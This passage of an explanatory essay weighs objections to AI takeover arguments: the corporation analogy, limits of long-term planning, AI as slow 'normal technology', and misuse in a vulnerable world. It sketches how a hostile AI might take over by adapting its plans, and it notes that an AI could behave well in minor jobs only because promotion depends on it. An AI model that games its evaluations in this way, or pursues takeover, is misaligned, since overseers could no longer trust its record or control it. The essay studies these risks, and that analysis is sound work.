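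Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do things no individual could, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them. Grace accepts that there may be such a difference, but the argument then has to include it as a premise. The premise would be that AI can manage without human help, which today's systems can't.

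### Long plans and slow institutions

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that extra intelligence helps less with plans that span months or years, because chance events build up. They cite the limited success of very clever people in business and politics as evidence. They expect AI to be far better than people at tasks with quick feedback, such as programming, but think people could use AI tools for those tasks, do the long-term planning themselves, and keep up with an AI that planned for itself.

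However, a takeover might not need accurate long-term forecasts. A pinball player can keep the ball in play without predicting its path, and an AI could adjust its plans as events unfolded. It would also choose a plan that took a week over one that took years, if both were available. And AI tools can help people compete with a hostile AI only if the tools are trustworthy. Grace also thinks people with good tools might keep up, but expects an independent AI to have the largest advantage when a situation changes quickly. Barak and Edelman's objection is therefore most convincing against slow takeovers that depend on predicting the behavior of many people.

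Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. In their view, new abilities become useful only when someone has turned them into products and organisations have learned to use them. This process is especially slow where mistakes could kill people. They also expect that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone let it control something important. That would give people time to find faults and restrict what the AI could do.

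The slow progress of AI-designed drugs through clinical trials fits this view. But a record of good behaviour in minor jobs is weaker evidence if the AI can tell that its promotion depends on behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. The 2026 tie between professional forecasters and bots on Metaculus is consistent with that, although the bots had caught up quickly. If bots take a clear lead, one of the essay's main examples of a limit on AI's power will have turned out to be wrong.

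### Dangerous technology without a takeover

Nielsen thinks people who debate takeover overlook the main danger, which is the power that AI gives its users. His concern rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. If so, a superintelligence that always obeyed its users could still cause a catastrophe by helping one of them develop it.

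The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why competence matters. It had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the end of the world. Although one historian writes that police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, the cult's attacks killed dozens. The cult had the intention and much of the material but lacked the skill to use them as it hoped. Advanced AI could supply that skill.

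Only one such group would have to succeed. If each of 10,000 groups had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63%. Competition between AIs wouldn't reduce this risk, and might increase it by giving more people access to powerful models. Nielsen therefore worries that work on making AI obedient could do harm overall by making AI more profitable and speeding up its development.

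Nobody knows whether a technology this cheap and destructive exists, and people have sometimes abandoned dangerous research in time. Scientists working towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, publicly gave up the work after concluding that such organisms might escape immune defences and cause mass extinctions. Nielsen accepts that institutions usually deal with new dangers as they arise, but doubts that they could keep up if AI produced many dangerous inventions quickly. Defenders would have AI too, but whether that would be enough depends on the technology. A company can patch software within days but may need months to make and distribute a vaccine.
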